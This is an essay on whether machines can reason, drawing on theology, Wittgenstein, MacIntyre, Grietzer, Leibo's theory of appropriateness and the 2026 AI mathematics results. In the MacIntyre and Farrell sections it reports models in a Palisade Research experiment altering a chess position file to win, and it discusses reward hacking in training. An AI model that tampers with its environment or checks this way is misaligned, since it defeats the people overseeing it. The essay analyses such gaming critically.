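The most important theological premise connects truth to goodness. If both come from God, a mind that seeks truth wholeheartedly is already moving toward goodness. Without God, it is unclear why seeking truth should lead to goodness, so a secular reader still has to account for Smith's careful poisoner.

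### Excluding machines in advance

Critics complain that these traditions have settled the question by definition. If thinking requires a soul that no machine can have, no machine can think, and there is no point in testing one.

The complaint is fair when applied to Muammar and Azlan. They did offer evidence, pointing out that after seventy years machines still could not generalise, adapt or reason across subjects. Machines can now do much of all three, but Muammar and Azlan could keep their conclusion because it rested on revelation, with the evidence only as support. They also expected AI researchers to redefine "intelligence" to fit whatever they built.

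The usual reply to the critic is that the functional definition of intelligence is also a choice. Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, writing about *Antiqua et Nova* in Commonweal, calls it "an article of faith" that human intelligence arises solely from the physical operations of the brain. Legg and Hutter chose to count understanding only if it raises an agent's score, so nothing about how a machine works inside could count against its intelligence. Requiring a soul has a similar problem, because it ignores what the machine does.

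Despite this reply, the two definitions are not equally good for every purpose. A devout Catholic can use a functional definition to compare two chess programs without giving up her belief in the soul, but an atheist cannot use the Catholic's own definition to compare anything. Even if materialism is a kind of faith, that is not evidence for the soul. Banchoff's own position is more open than the complaint suggests. He thinks the gap between people and machines may close if consciousness and free will turn out to have material causes that machines can replicate. He also thinks the Vatican underrates how well machines will imitate caring people.

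Belief in souls does not by itself exclude machines, either. Turing discussed this objection in 1950 and answered that God could give a soul to a machine. Engineers would then be doing what parents do, providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". *Kalām, Humans and AI* endorses the view that only God can bestow a soul. This means that engineers cannot make one, but God could still give one to something they had made. Humans are also not the only responsible beings in Islam. As Muammar and Azlan mention, the Qur'an holds jinn, who are unseen spirits, accountable for what they do. A believer who is sure that no machine could be a responsible being needs a further reason, such as the silence of scripture on the matter.

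Some believers see no need to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans. Yusuf Çelik, whose work Abdelnour describes, expects that AI will probably surpass people in intelligence. He thinks humans are distinguished by their capacity to respond to God's love through vulnerability, moral struggle and forgiveness. The Vatican could call machines intelligent with little difficulty, because it already teaches that a person's worth does not depend on any ability. It hesitates to do so because, like Pope Francis, it thinks the term can mislead people about what is most precious in a human being.

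## Reasoning as something learned inside practices and traditions

Aquinas thought that reasoning starts from something a person simply sees. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who sees something different. The pupil has learned to continue number series, and when his teacher says "add 2" he continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher tells him to look at what he has done, he answers that he went on in the same way.

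The teacher will find it hard to show the pupil that he is wrong. He has understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 and so on". Her examples stopped at 1000, so they fit his rule as well as hers. If she explains what she means by "the same", he may also interpret the explanation in his own way. She can insist that she always meant 1002 to follow 1000, but she had probably never thought about that number. Legg and Hutter would call her rule simpler, but in a language with one short word for the pupil's rule, hers would take longer to explain.

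### Whether correctness needs a community

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Saul Kripke (1982) took the lesson to be that nothing about the pupil on his own, whether his past answers or anything in his mind, makes one continuation right. We say that someone is adding when his answers agree with ours, and we correct him when they don't. With nobody to correct him, whatever seemed right to him would be right.

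Taken strictly, this view would make arithmetic a matter of majority opinion, but a whole community can miscount. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected that a castaway could follow a rule alone if he had a regular way of applying it and checking himself. Wittgenstein also distinguished agreement in opinions from agreement in a "form of life". On a milder reading, people share ways of teaching and checking sums, and without some such practice there would be no answer to what comes after 1000, but they don't decide the answer by a vote. This reading is easier to believe and is enough for what follows.

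Peter Winch (1958) applied the idea to social life in *The Idea of a Social Science*. Someone who puts a cross on a piece of paper is voting only if he lives in a country with elections and understands roughly what the cross does. Winch thought that to understand what people are doing, an observer has to learn their own standards for doing it properly. He argued that a dog trained to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its master gives the word has been conditioned to respond that way, whereas a person who has learned a rule knows that there is a right way to apply it.

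Like Wittgenstein's pupil, a machine that learns from examples is given cases that fit many rules, and only new cases show which rule it has learned. Moral words raise the same difficulty. A pupil might agree that it is cruel to torment dogs and horses, then say that it is not cruel to torment foxes and that he is using the word just as we taught him. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, John McDowell (1981) doubted that someone who did not share a community's concerns could work out how its members would apply such a word to new cases. Language models make this doubt harder to maintain, because they apply "cruel" to new cases much as people do, and it is far from clear that they share anyone's concerns.

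In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that much knowledge belongs to communities, and that people pick it up by living among those who have it. He concluded that a machine can copy actions that people perform the same way every time, but fails when the right action depends on the occasion. For instance, a calculator converts a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres, but a person giving her height says 175.

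For similar reasons, Collins expected that no computer would be fluent in a human language until it was part of a human society. Chatbots became fluent anyway, and they give the answer 175. He could reply that they learned from text written by people who were part of a society, but that would mean the text contains more of a society's unstated knowledge than he had supposed. His own experience supports the same conclusion. After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered technical questions so well that most of the physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his. He had never worked on a detector, but he had spent those years among people who could correct him when he talked nonsense.

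### Chess for candy

Alasdair MacIntyre made the best-known modern case that people learn to reason about what is good by joining in shared activities, which he called practices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, two conflicting sets of values shaped his early life: those of a Gaelic culture of farmers, fishermen and storytellers, and those of a modern world that preferred theories to stories. In *After Virtue* (1981) he complained that people now use moral language mostly to manipulate one another, and he looked for an alternative in practices.

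Yoston (2019) explains in *Staying Grounded* that a practice is a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People achieve its goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they come to understand better what excellence involves, so the standards can improve. MacIntyre counted the sciences, games, family life and architecture as practices, but not bricklaying. Only people who play chess, or something very like it, can gain its internal goods, such as the particular kind of analytical skill it develops. Money and fame are external goods because a chess player could also get them in other ways, such as by singing.

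MacIntyre imagined a very bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers her candy for one game a week and more if she wins, and always plays so that winning is hard but possible. She now has a reason to play and to win, but also every reason to cheat if she can get away with it, because a dishonest win earns as much candy as an honest one. MacIntyre hopes that chess will eventually matter to her for its own sake. Cheating would then be pointless, because she would want to play well and cheating wouldn't help her do that.

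Yoston adds that if every chess player cheated, the notion of excellence in chess would disappear and chess would stop being a practice. Practices therefore need some honesty to survive. But this doesn't make chess players good people, since someone who never cheats at chess can still swindle his family. MacIntyre knew that practices were not enough, and thought that a person also has to ask how chess, work and family fit together in one life.

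A system that learns by reward looks rather like the child in her first weeks. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told language models to win against a much stronger chess program, and some of them altered the file that recorded the position. The comparison is limited, because the child wants the candy and a model need not want its reward. Training may leave the model with a habit of playing well or a habit of tampering. If tampering earns reward and nobody notices, training will strengthen that habit.

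MacIntyre accepts that the child may start playing chess for candy, so learning by reward does not by itself keep a machine outside a practice. The adult could test whether the child's motives have changed by no longer giving her candy and leaving her alone with the board. Developers can run a similar test by putting a model in a setting where it isn't scored and cheating is easy. If it still plays honestly, it has at least acquired honest habits. It is harder to establish whether chess matters to the model, for the same reasons that Haugeland's kind of caring was hard to test.

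### Can a tradition be wrong?

People disagree about what their practices are for. MacIntyre called a living tradition an argument carried on through history, partly about the goods it exists to pursue. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he said that standards of reasoning belong to traditions too. Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that, for MacIntyre, there are "rationalities rather than rationality" and no neutral standpoint from which to judge between them. Even liberals who try to judge everyone impartially use the standards of liberalism, which MacIntyre counts as one more tradition.

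One worry about this view is relativism. If a slave-owning society can justify slavery by its own standards, its critics seem to be saying only that they have different standards.

MacIntyre answers that a tradition can fail by its own standards. He calls this an epistemological crisis, in which a tradition's ways of making sense of the world no longer work and its members stop trusting their own judgment. To resolve the crisis, they must solve the problems that caused it, explain why their old beliefs were open to this kind of failure, and show how the solution fits into the longer story of the tradition. Sometimes they cannot do this but a rival tradition can, which gives them reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival understands the failure better. One of MacIntyre's examples is Galileo, whose physics solved problems that late medieval astronomers could not and explained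 why they had been stuck.

So a tradition can be defeated in argument, which a simple relativist would deny, but nothing guarantees that a bad one will be. Yoston imagines a tradition whose standards of reasoning cause its crises, and whose members are inventive enough to patch up each crisis by those same standards, so every patch looks to them like a success. A slave-owning society might go on like this for centuries, revising its justification for slavery whenever slaves did something it had implied they could not do. MacIntyre has to hope that a better rival tradition comes along and that people listen, and Yoston notes that MacIntyre expects this to happen only rarely.

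MacIntyre did not think surviving a crisis entitles anyone to feel certain. He complained that philosophers usually behave like Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers she was wrong and moves straight to a new certainty. Lutz says MacIntyre preferred Hamlet, who learns from his crisis that he may be wrong again.

A language model can argue as an Aristotelian, a Confucian or a liberal on request. MacIntyre would probably say that such a model belongs to no tradition, even though it might look like the neutral judge he said could not exist. A crisis begins when a belief that someone has relied on fails, and a system that changes its standpoint whenever a user asks has not relied on any belief. Developers do train chatbots towards a fairly steady outlook, which may be the nearest thing they have to an upbringing. However, a company chooses that outlook, and the models have little part in the debate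 about whether it chose well.

### Acting without goals

The writer Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. People instead align their actions to practices, in a sense of the word inspired by MacIntyre. For example, when two friends talk late into the night, their talk is part of the friendship rather than a way to produce a quantity of it, and it also makes the friendship deeper. Grietzer thus rejects an assumption shared by Bostrom and many of his critics, who disagree about whether a rational agent would revise its goals but assume that it acts for the sake of them.

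Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness tries to promote it kindly. Likewise, democrats should promote democracy democratically. He imagines a government that sets up a secret police to kill opponents of democracy and pays it more whenever it reports finding opponents. The police would then have a reason to keep finding them, and might distort the effort to promote democracy.

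Mathematics is his main example, and he takes it from an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao on what makes mathematics good. Tao listed qualities such as elegance and rigour, then added that the very best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many different kinds. Grietzer thinks this reveals what sort of thing mathematical excellence is. Excellent work tends to cause more excellent work, rather as being healthy now tends to keep a tiger healthy for the next five minutes. (He doesn't offer this as a full definition of good mathematics, or of a healthy tiger.)

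A eudaimonic practice, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, is a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions, and resources. It is eudaimonic because actions that score highly by its criteria reliably, though not always, lead to more high-scoring actions later. A mathematician in such a practice rarely has to choose between doing excellent work and doing the work that will most help mathematics. In Grietzer's example of an exception, a billionaire promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

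For virtues such as kindness and honesty, he sketches a decision rule. Let x(a) be how honest an action a is, and X(a) the total honesty the agent can expect from its later actions if it does a. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

f(x(a)) + g(X(a))

where f and g both have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose that f cannot exceed 10 and g cannot exceed 3. An official can tell an awkward truth, which scores 9 now and 1 for the future, or lie her way into a post where she could do decades of honest work, which scores 2 now and 3 for the future. She tells the truth, by 10 to 5. If a slightly evasive answer scored 8 and 3, she would give that instead. An agent that simply added up honesty without limits would tell the lie if the career ahead was long enough.

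Grietzer also considers how to train such an agent. The adult in MacIntyre's story would have to reward the quality of each move instead of the win, and limit the total so that no amount of candy was worth a very bad move. The child might still learn to please the adult instead of playing well. Grietzer suggests using the trained model to build a better judge, provided human experts agree that the judge is better, and then repeating the process.

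A more serious problem is that bad practices can also promote themselves. An army that conquers one province gains soldiers and gold for conquering the next, and great generals have raised the standards of conquest. Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves in this way. His definition therefore does not separate good practices from bad ones, and he needs kindness and honesty to regulate the others. He also finds it hard to say where mathematics ends. It is unclear whether a mathematician taking the bus to her office is doing mathematics, and an AI mathematician might regard harvesting the earth for computing power as part of its proof.

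A reader commenting on The Gradient's Substack page objects that Grietzer never says what excellence would be for a machine. If a machine's nature is to optimise, his formula amounts to "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If its nature is something else, he needs to explain what that is and why it would lead to human virtues. The commenter also finds Grietzer inconsistent, because he says that imposing outside standards damages a practice, yet he would impose human practices on machines from outside.

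*Intelligence as a human life form* (Ferraris, 2024) gives some support to this objection. It argues that a living thing exists for no purpose beyond itself, and that society adds purposes to a life already under way. A machine has only the purpose its makers gave it. But the seven-year-old did not choose chess either. Every initiation begins with other people's standards and succeeds if the newcomer makes them her own. A child who finds chess boring can also refuse it and take up the violin. Developers made language models out of human writing, so the models had no earlier way of life for human practices to replace. It is unclear whether a model has inclinations of its own that could lead it to refuse.

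### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to outdo mathematicians at the activity Grietzer had used as his main example. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Counterexamples made up only 21 per cent of the 372, so the model was not merely good at finding exceptions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*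 (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

These systems had never attended a seminar or shared an office with a mathematician. They could not have produced these results if first-rate reasoning in a field required ordinary membership of its community. Anyone who holds that reasoning depends on practices must either deny that the results are excellent mathematics or accept that a machine can join a practice in some other way.

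In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step, and many of OpenAI's proofs came with code in Lean, a programming language for such checking. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp and use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede think that a real solution needs both kinds of proof, and that OpenAI certainly provided an answer on Navier–Stokes but perhaps not a solution.

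This defence may not last, because De Toffoli and Duede expect future systems to produce proofs that are both checkable and intelligible. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with the model Claude, already talks about the proof in that way. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the work towards a situation that resembled a simpler one, and that Claude then far outpaced him. He found Claude's ideas beautiful and expects others to simplify the proof, which runs to roughly 250,000 pages. Standards of understanding can also change. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that humans had already produced proofs too long for any one mathematician to absorb.

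A better defence is that solving problems was never the whole of mathematics. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, wrote in September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In MacIntyre's terms, understanding is an internal good of mathematics, and the prestige of a famous solution is an external one. Mathematicians share the blame with AI companies for confusing the two. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a professor with 45 years in the field admits that over the past century mathematicians came to give more prestige to solutions than to understanding.

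Tao's complaint about the AI companies directly tests Grietzer's definition. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao says that the companies are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. An open problem is valuable partly because people invent so much while failing to solve it. If Tao is right, a solution can look excellent and still make later good work less likely. Grietzer could say that such a solution was not excellent in the full sense, but unless he had some way of telling this in advance, his claim that excellence breeds excellence could never turn out false. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them. If so, the work would be excellent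 by Grietzer's definition, even if the model that produced it did not care about mathematics.

The other option is to count training on the record of a practice as a kind of initiation into it. When the Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians did not ask for OpenAI's work, Aaronson jokingly imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan is a useful case because he learned much of his mathematics in India from a book that listed thousands of results with hardly any proofs, and he made remarkable discoveries before he had worked with any leading mathematician. Some of his claims about prime numbers were false, and Hardy helped him to see why. His example shows that a person can enter a practice largely through its written record and do excellent work in it before its members have accepted him.

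The written record a language model learns from is far larger than Ramanujan's book and includes long arguments about which questions matter. Training also corrects the model, as Hardy corrected Ramanujan. For skill, this seems close enough to initiation. But Ramanujan loved numbers and chose what to work on, whereas OpenAI chose its model's problems, which generations of mathematicians had already judged worth solving. A model that turned down a hard but pointless problem and proposed a fruitful one that nobody had thought of would be better evidence of membership.

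Mathematics may also be unusual in how little a model can gain by cheating. If it earns reward only when Lean accepts its proof, the surest way to get the reward is to prove the theorem. The main way left to cheat is to prove a slightly different statement, so somebody has to check that the formal version matches the original problem. A machine could therefore become a superb mathematician without caring about mathematics. Kindness and justice have no equivalent of Lean. When people rate a chatbot's advice on how to treat a dying parent, an answer that only sounds wise can earn as much reward as a wise one.

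## Human-likeness as culturally learned appropriateness

Psychologists can test a scientific counterpart of MacIntyre's claim that people learn to reason from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of why humans are so much cleverer than other apes. One is that a bigger brain improves every mental ability, so even a small child should beat an ape at most things. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved a special talent for learning from others and use it to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, a child too young for school should be far ahead of an ape on social tasks but about level on tasks about the physical world.

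The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities and work out causes. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and recognising what a person was trying to do. These were some of the scores, as percentages of correct responses:

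| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |

This is roughly what the cultural hypothesis predicts. The chimpanzees even did much better than the children with the stick, though each participant had only one try. Dogs, which people have bred to live among them, showed a similar split in earlier studies, doing worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

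All the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies found no sign of this, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. They are more concerned that the children also did better on causal tasks such as the one with the noise. Humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The children had also been talking for about a year, so the results cannot separate an evolved talent from early practice. None of the tasks tested whether a child could tell right from wrong.

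### Know-how that nobody worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this talent for learning from others lets know-how accumulate over generations until it exceeds what any individual could work out. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who relied on her own reasoning might well skip the other steps. The poisoning would then take years to appear, and she would have little reason to blame her cooking. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without this method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

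A cook who copies her mother therefore does better than one who trusts her own reasoning. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describe a similar case among the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania. In a 2021 study, expert bow-makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The bows still provide most of the meat the Hadza eat.

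### Asking what someone like me would do

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues think most human conduct is like this. They set out their theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and developed it further in 2026. By appropriateness they mean fit with a community's expectations. The theory models people as if they answered three questions, which come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

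The theory assumes that each person's brain contains something like a large language model, which has learned from their culture how patterns usually continue. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. This brings back relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and likes apples. The network continues the pattern with "Alice eats the apple", and she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. If the banana were a plate, she wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network already makes eating one very improbable.

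In simplified form:

a ~ p(· | o, m)

Here o is what Alice observes, m is what she remembers, and p gives the probability of each possible continuation. The symbol ~ means that her action, a, is drawn from those probabilities. For example, "eats the apple" might have a probability of 0.8 before she remembers Bob's request and 0.1 afterwards. Unlike the expected-utility formula, this one has no term for how good an outcome is.

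Leibo and colleagues want to explain five facts about norms:

1. Norms depend on context. A loud voice may be welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema. The theory accounts for this because the situation and the person's role are both part of the pattern that the network continues.
2. They are largely arbitrary, like wearing black at funerals. The network follows precedent, and almost any precedent can take hold.
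3. People usually follow them without thinking. With enough practice, a rule that someone once had to remember becomes part of the network itself.
4. They can change quickly. In one experiment, once about a quarter of a group held to a new convention, everyone else adopted it. Each person who switches sets a precedent for the others.
5. People maintain them by showing approval and disapproval. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear you, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

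The explanation of the fifth fact is weaker than the others, because the theory defines a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through its habits of approval and disapproval. The explanation of the third fact needs a qualification, since a written rule can conflict with a habit. On a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour and everybody drives at 75, a driver may obey the limit one day and follow the traffic the next.

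### Is rationality only a norm?

The theory treats rational choice as another thing people learn from their culture. Some people learn to list their options, predict the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. Economists reject papers that break the rules of this procedure, and a manager who ignores it may get into trouble. If the network starts from the statement that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, it continues the way business books do. Leibo and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour needs no basic reward signal in the brain.

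People do learn this procedure, and many manage without it. But it doesn't follow that a way of reasoning is good only because a community approves of it. Half-processed manioc is poisonous even if a whole village approves of the recipe. Leibo and colleagues accept that some communities, including scientists, have norms under which the physical world determines whether an answer is correct. Some ways of reasoning can then be better than others at avoiding cyanide, which is all a defender of instrumental intelligence needs to show.

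Tipping shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. Dana is passing through New York and leaves $8 on a restaurant bill of $40, although she will never see the waiter again. If she cared only about money, she would leave nothing, so a reward theorist has to add another motive, such as guilt. If each dollar is worth one point to her and leaving no tip gives her 12 points of guilt, tipping scores −8 and not tipping scores −12, so she tips. A week later she eats in Tokyo, where people do not usually tip, and leaves nothing. The theorist has to set her guilt there at zero.

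In terms of appropriateness, Dana tips about a fifth of the bill in a New York restaurant because that is what customers there do. In Tokyo, customers don't tip, so she just pays the bill and leaves. Explaining her behavior this way doesn't require putting a number on the guilt she would feel about not tipping.

A reward theorist could reply that Dana likes to do what people expect, which explains her behavior in both cities with one preference. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain how she came to have that preference. Leibo and colleagues can explain it by her upbringing, and they add that tastes often follow from habits. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. However, Leibo and colleagues' theory is so flexible that if Dana had left nothing in New York, they could have said she was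 acting as a person short of money does. They grant that both approaches can account for all the facts, and argue that theirs is simpler.

The theory may not look simpler, since it puts an entire language model inside Dana's head to avoid one number for guilt. Leibo and colleagues answer that a reward theory also needs such a network to supply common sense, so leaving out the reward only makes the theory simpler. This argument assumes that all motives come from culture, but a newborn baby cries with hunger before it has learned any norms. The theory begins with adults who already have a culture, so it may explain Dana's tip better than her desire for dinner. Leibo and colleagues also admit that it suggests no obvious role for dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists link to reward.

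### People as language models

If the theory is right, a language model resembles a person more than a pure optimiser does. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected this to be difficult, because somebody would have to write a reward function that covered every such exception. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, and its users can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

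The resemblance is partly an assumption, since the theory models people as language models from the start. Some independent evidence supports it. Researchers who recorded brain activity while people listened to a podcast found that the brain predicts the next word before hearing it and registers surprise when the prediction is wrong, much as a language model does. But this evidence is about how people follow speech, and it does not show that they choose what to do by predicting what they will do.

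The theory also does not imply that a model is human in other ways. A child learns what is appropriate partly from the facial expressions of people she loves, while a model learns it mostly from text and then from ratings by strangers.

### Rosa Parks and the first person to object

A theory that explains conduct by what a community expects also has to explain people who defy their community. On 1 December 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Leibo and colleagues call people like her norm entrepreneurs, who break a norm openly to weaken it. They also stress that everyone belongs to several communities. Parks was secretary of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and what a person like her did in that situation differed from what the bus driver expected. The theory also implies that one person can rarely change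 a norm among strangers, and in Montgomery thousands of people stayed off the buses for more than a year.

So the theory can explain why Parks stayed in her seat, but it has more trouble explaining what she would have meant by calling segregation wrong. Leibo and colleagues think that when people call something moral, they assert that their community approves of it, and so encourage others to do it. By this account, "segregation is wrong" was true among Parks's friends and false among the white people of Montgomery, and the two groups were not really disagreeing. Leibo and colleagues could answer that people who use moral language claim to speak for a wide community, or even for everyone, so Parks would have been speaking for more people than just her friends. But then whether she was right depends on how many people agreed with her. The first person to condemn slavery in a society where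 everyone accepted it would have been mistaken until she had won enough people over.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish what is appropriate from what is good. They write that there is "no neat mapping" between the two, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. Because their theory describes how people behave, it leaves open the possibility that a whole society is wrong about morality, but it doesn't provide a way to find out what is right.

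Appropriate conduct also differs from moral understanding. In a hospital where all the staff call patients who are about to pass the four-hour limit first, it is appropriate to call a woman with a sprained wrist before a man who has turned grey, even though he probably needs care sooner. Someone can also do the right thing without knowing why. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a family that eats its dead pet dog, many kept condemning it after they ran out of reasons. Leibo and colleagues explain this by a norm that people have absorbed but cannot put into words. If much of human morality works like this, people often act well without understanding why, in Hills's sense. A machine that did the same would be like us in that respect, but this would not show that it understands.

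### Print, markets and chatbots

A rival view accepts that models are full of human culture but denies that this makes them like people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. In a separate essay, Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, calls such models a new form of information retrieval rather than minds.

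Farrell and colleagues thought chatbots seem like agents because people have always passed on information through characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In their view, a real agent can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise its picture of that world in light of evidence, and invent new goals. They thought large models were not agents of this kind and that making them bigger would not change that, but they did not rule out that other artificial systems might one day have these abilities.

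The sociologist James Evans co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 paper on appropriateness, so the two views are presumably not completely opposed. Both treat a model as a product of what people have written. But Leibo and colleagues emphasise that people, like models, mostly reproduce their culture, while Farrell and colleagues emphasise that people also add to it, writing that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation".

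This is a difficulty for the theory of appropriateness. Somebody had to be the first to leave grated manioc for two days, and she can't have done it because people like her did. The theory allows the network to combine several influences into behaviour that none of them would have produced alone. A cook might also have left the pulp by accident and noticed later that her family stayed well. Henrich, too, attributes much of innovation to luck and to the mixing of existing ideas. But Leibo and colleagues think that individual trial and error has only a small influence on what people do. This may be true of most people most of the time, but a few exceptions are enough to change a culture.

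Invention is now a problem for Farrell and colleagues' view as well. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 solved open problems, so the model could not have retrieved them from the mathematics it had learned. Defenders of the view can say that the model recombined what mathematicians had already written, and it probably did, but most mathematicians do the same.

### Agents made from culture

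In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". They knew that developers also trained models on human ratings and had begun building models that reason at length before answering, but they replied that the ratings came from people and that even the newest models usually started from a conversation with a user. Five months later, Farrell still thought events were supporting his view. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes him observing that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had started to play down talk of artificial general intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) kept the same position in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

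The description fits the systems of late 2026 less well. A coding agent that works for days runs its program, reads the error message, revises its diagnosis and tries something else. It is acting on a changing environment and updating its picture of that environment, two of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues reserved for agents. The models that altered the chess file in Palisade's experiment found a way to win that nobody had asked for. It is less clear that these systems invent new goals, since people still choose most of their tasks.

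Training by reward also weakens the comparison with people. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues could still write that the most powerful AI systems had learned by imitating human language, not through reinforcement learning. The more a developer rewards a model for results, the less its behaviour depends on what a person would do. A model that has learned to act like a human cleaner puts aside a phone it finds on the floor, but if further training rewards it only for an empty floor, it may learn to throw the phone away.

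Farrell and colleagues are still right that these systems depend on what people have written, and that it matters who owns them. But a social technology can also act. They count a tax office as one, and it pursues people who do not pay. They could answer that a tax office acts only through its officials, who are agents in the full sense. A coding agent, however, may make thousands of decisions in a row without a person making any of them.

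## What people in different societies call intelligent

McCarthy's description of the AI problem depends on what people would call intelligent in a human, which may vary between societies. Psychologists have asked people in several societies whom they call intelligent, and in many places people mention respect, kindness or reliability.

These answers are more direct evidence of how people use words than of what minds are like. Russian has one everyday word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm, but Russians can still tell the two apart. Similarly, a language could have one word for cleverness and kindness together, and its speakers could still know many clever people who are unkind.

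### Whom to send on an errand

The psychologist Robert Serpell followed 50 children from Chewa farming villages in Katete, a district of eastern Zambia, for fourteen years. In *Cultural challenges for the design of schooling*, Serpell (2007) explains that he did not want to steer adults towards the idea of ability that schools use. His team therefore gathered children of about the same age, checked that the adult knew each of them by name, and described an everyday situation. For example, they asked the adult to imagine washing clothes by the stream and finding the usual drying place muddy, then asked which of the girls the adult would send to find another place, and why. If the adult mentioned age or family, the interviewers pressed for a better reason, since the girls were close in age and belonged to the same community.

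The answers led Serpell to *nzelu*, the nearest Chewa word to "intelligence", and to two narrower words, *ku-chenjela*, which is close to cleverness, and *ku-tumikila*, which is close to responsibility. A passage from Serpell's book, quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, defines *nzelu* as combining "cognitive alacrity with social responsibility". A girl who quickly found a dry place for the washing but then wandered off and left it there would have the alacrity but not the responsibility that *nzelu* requires.

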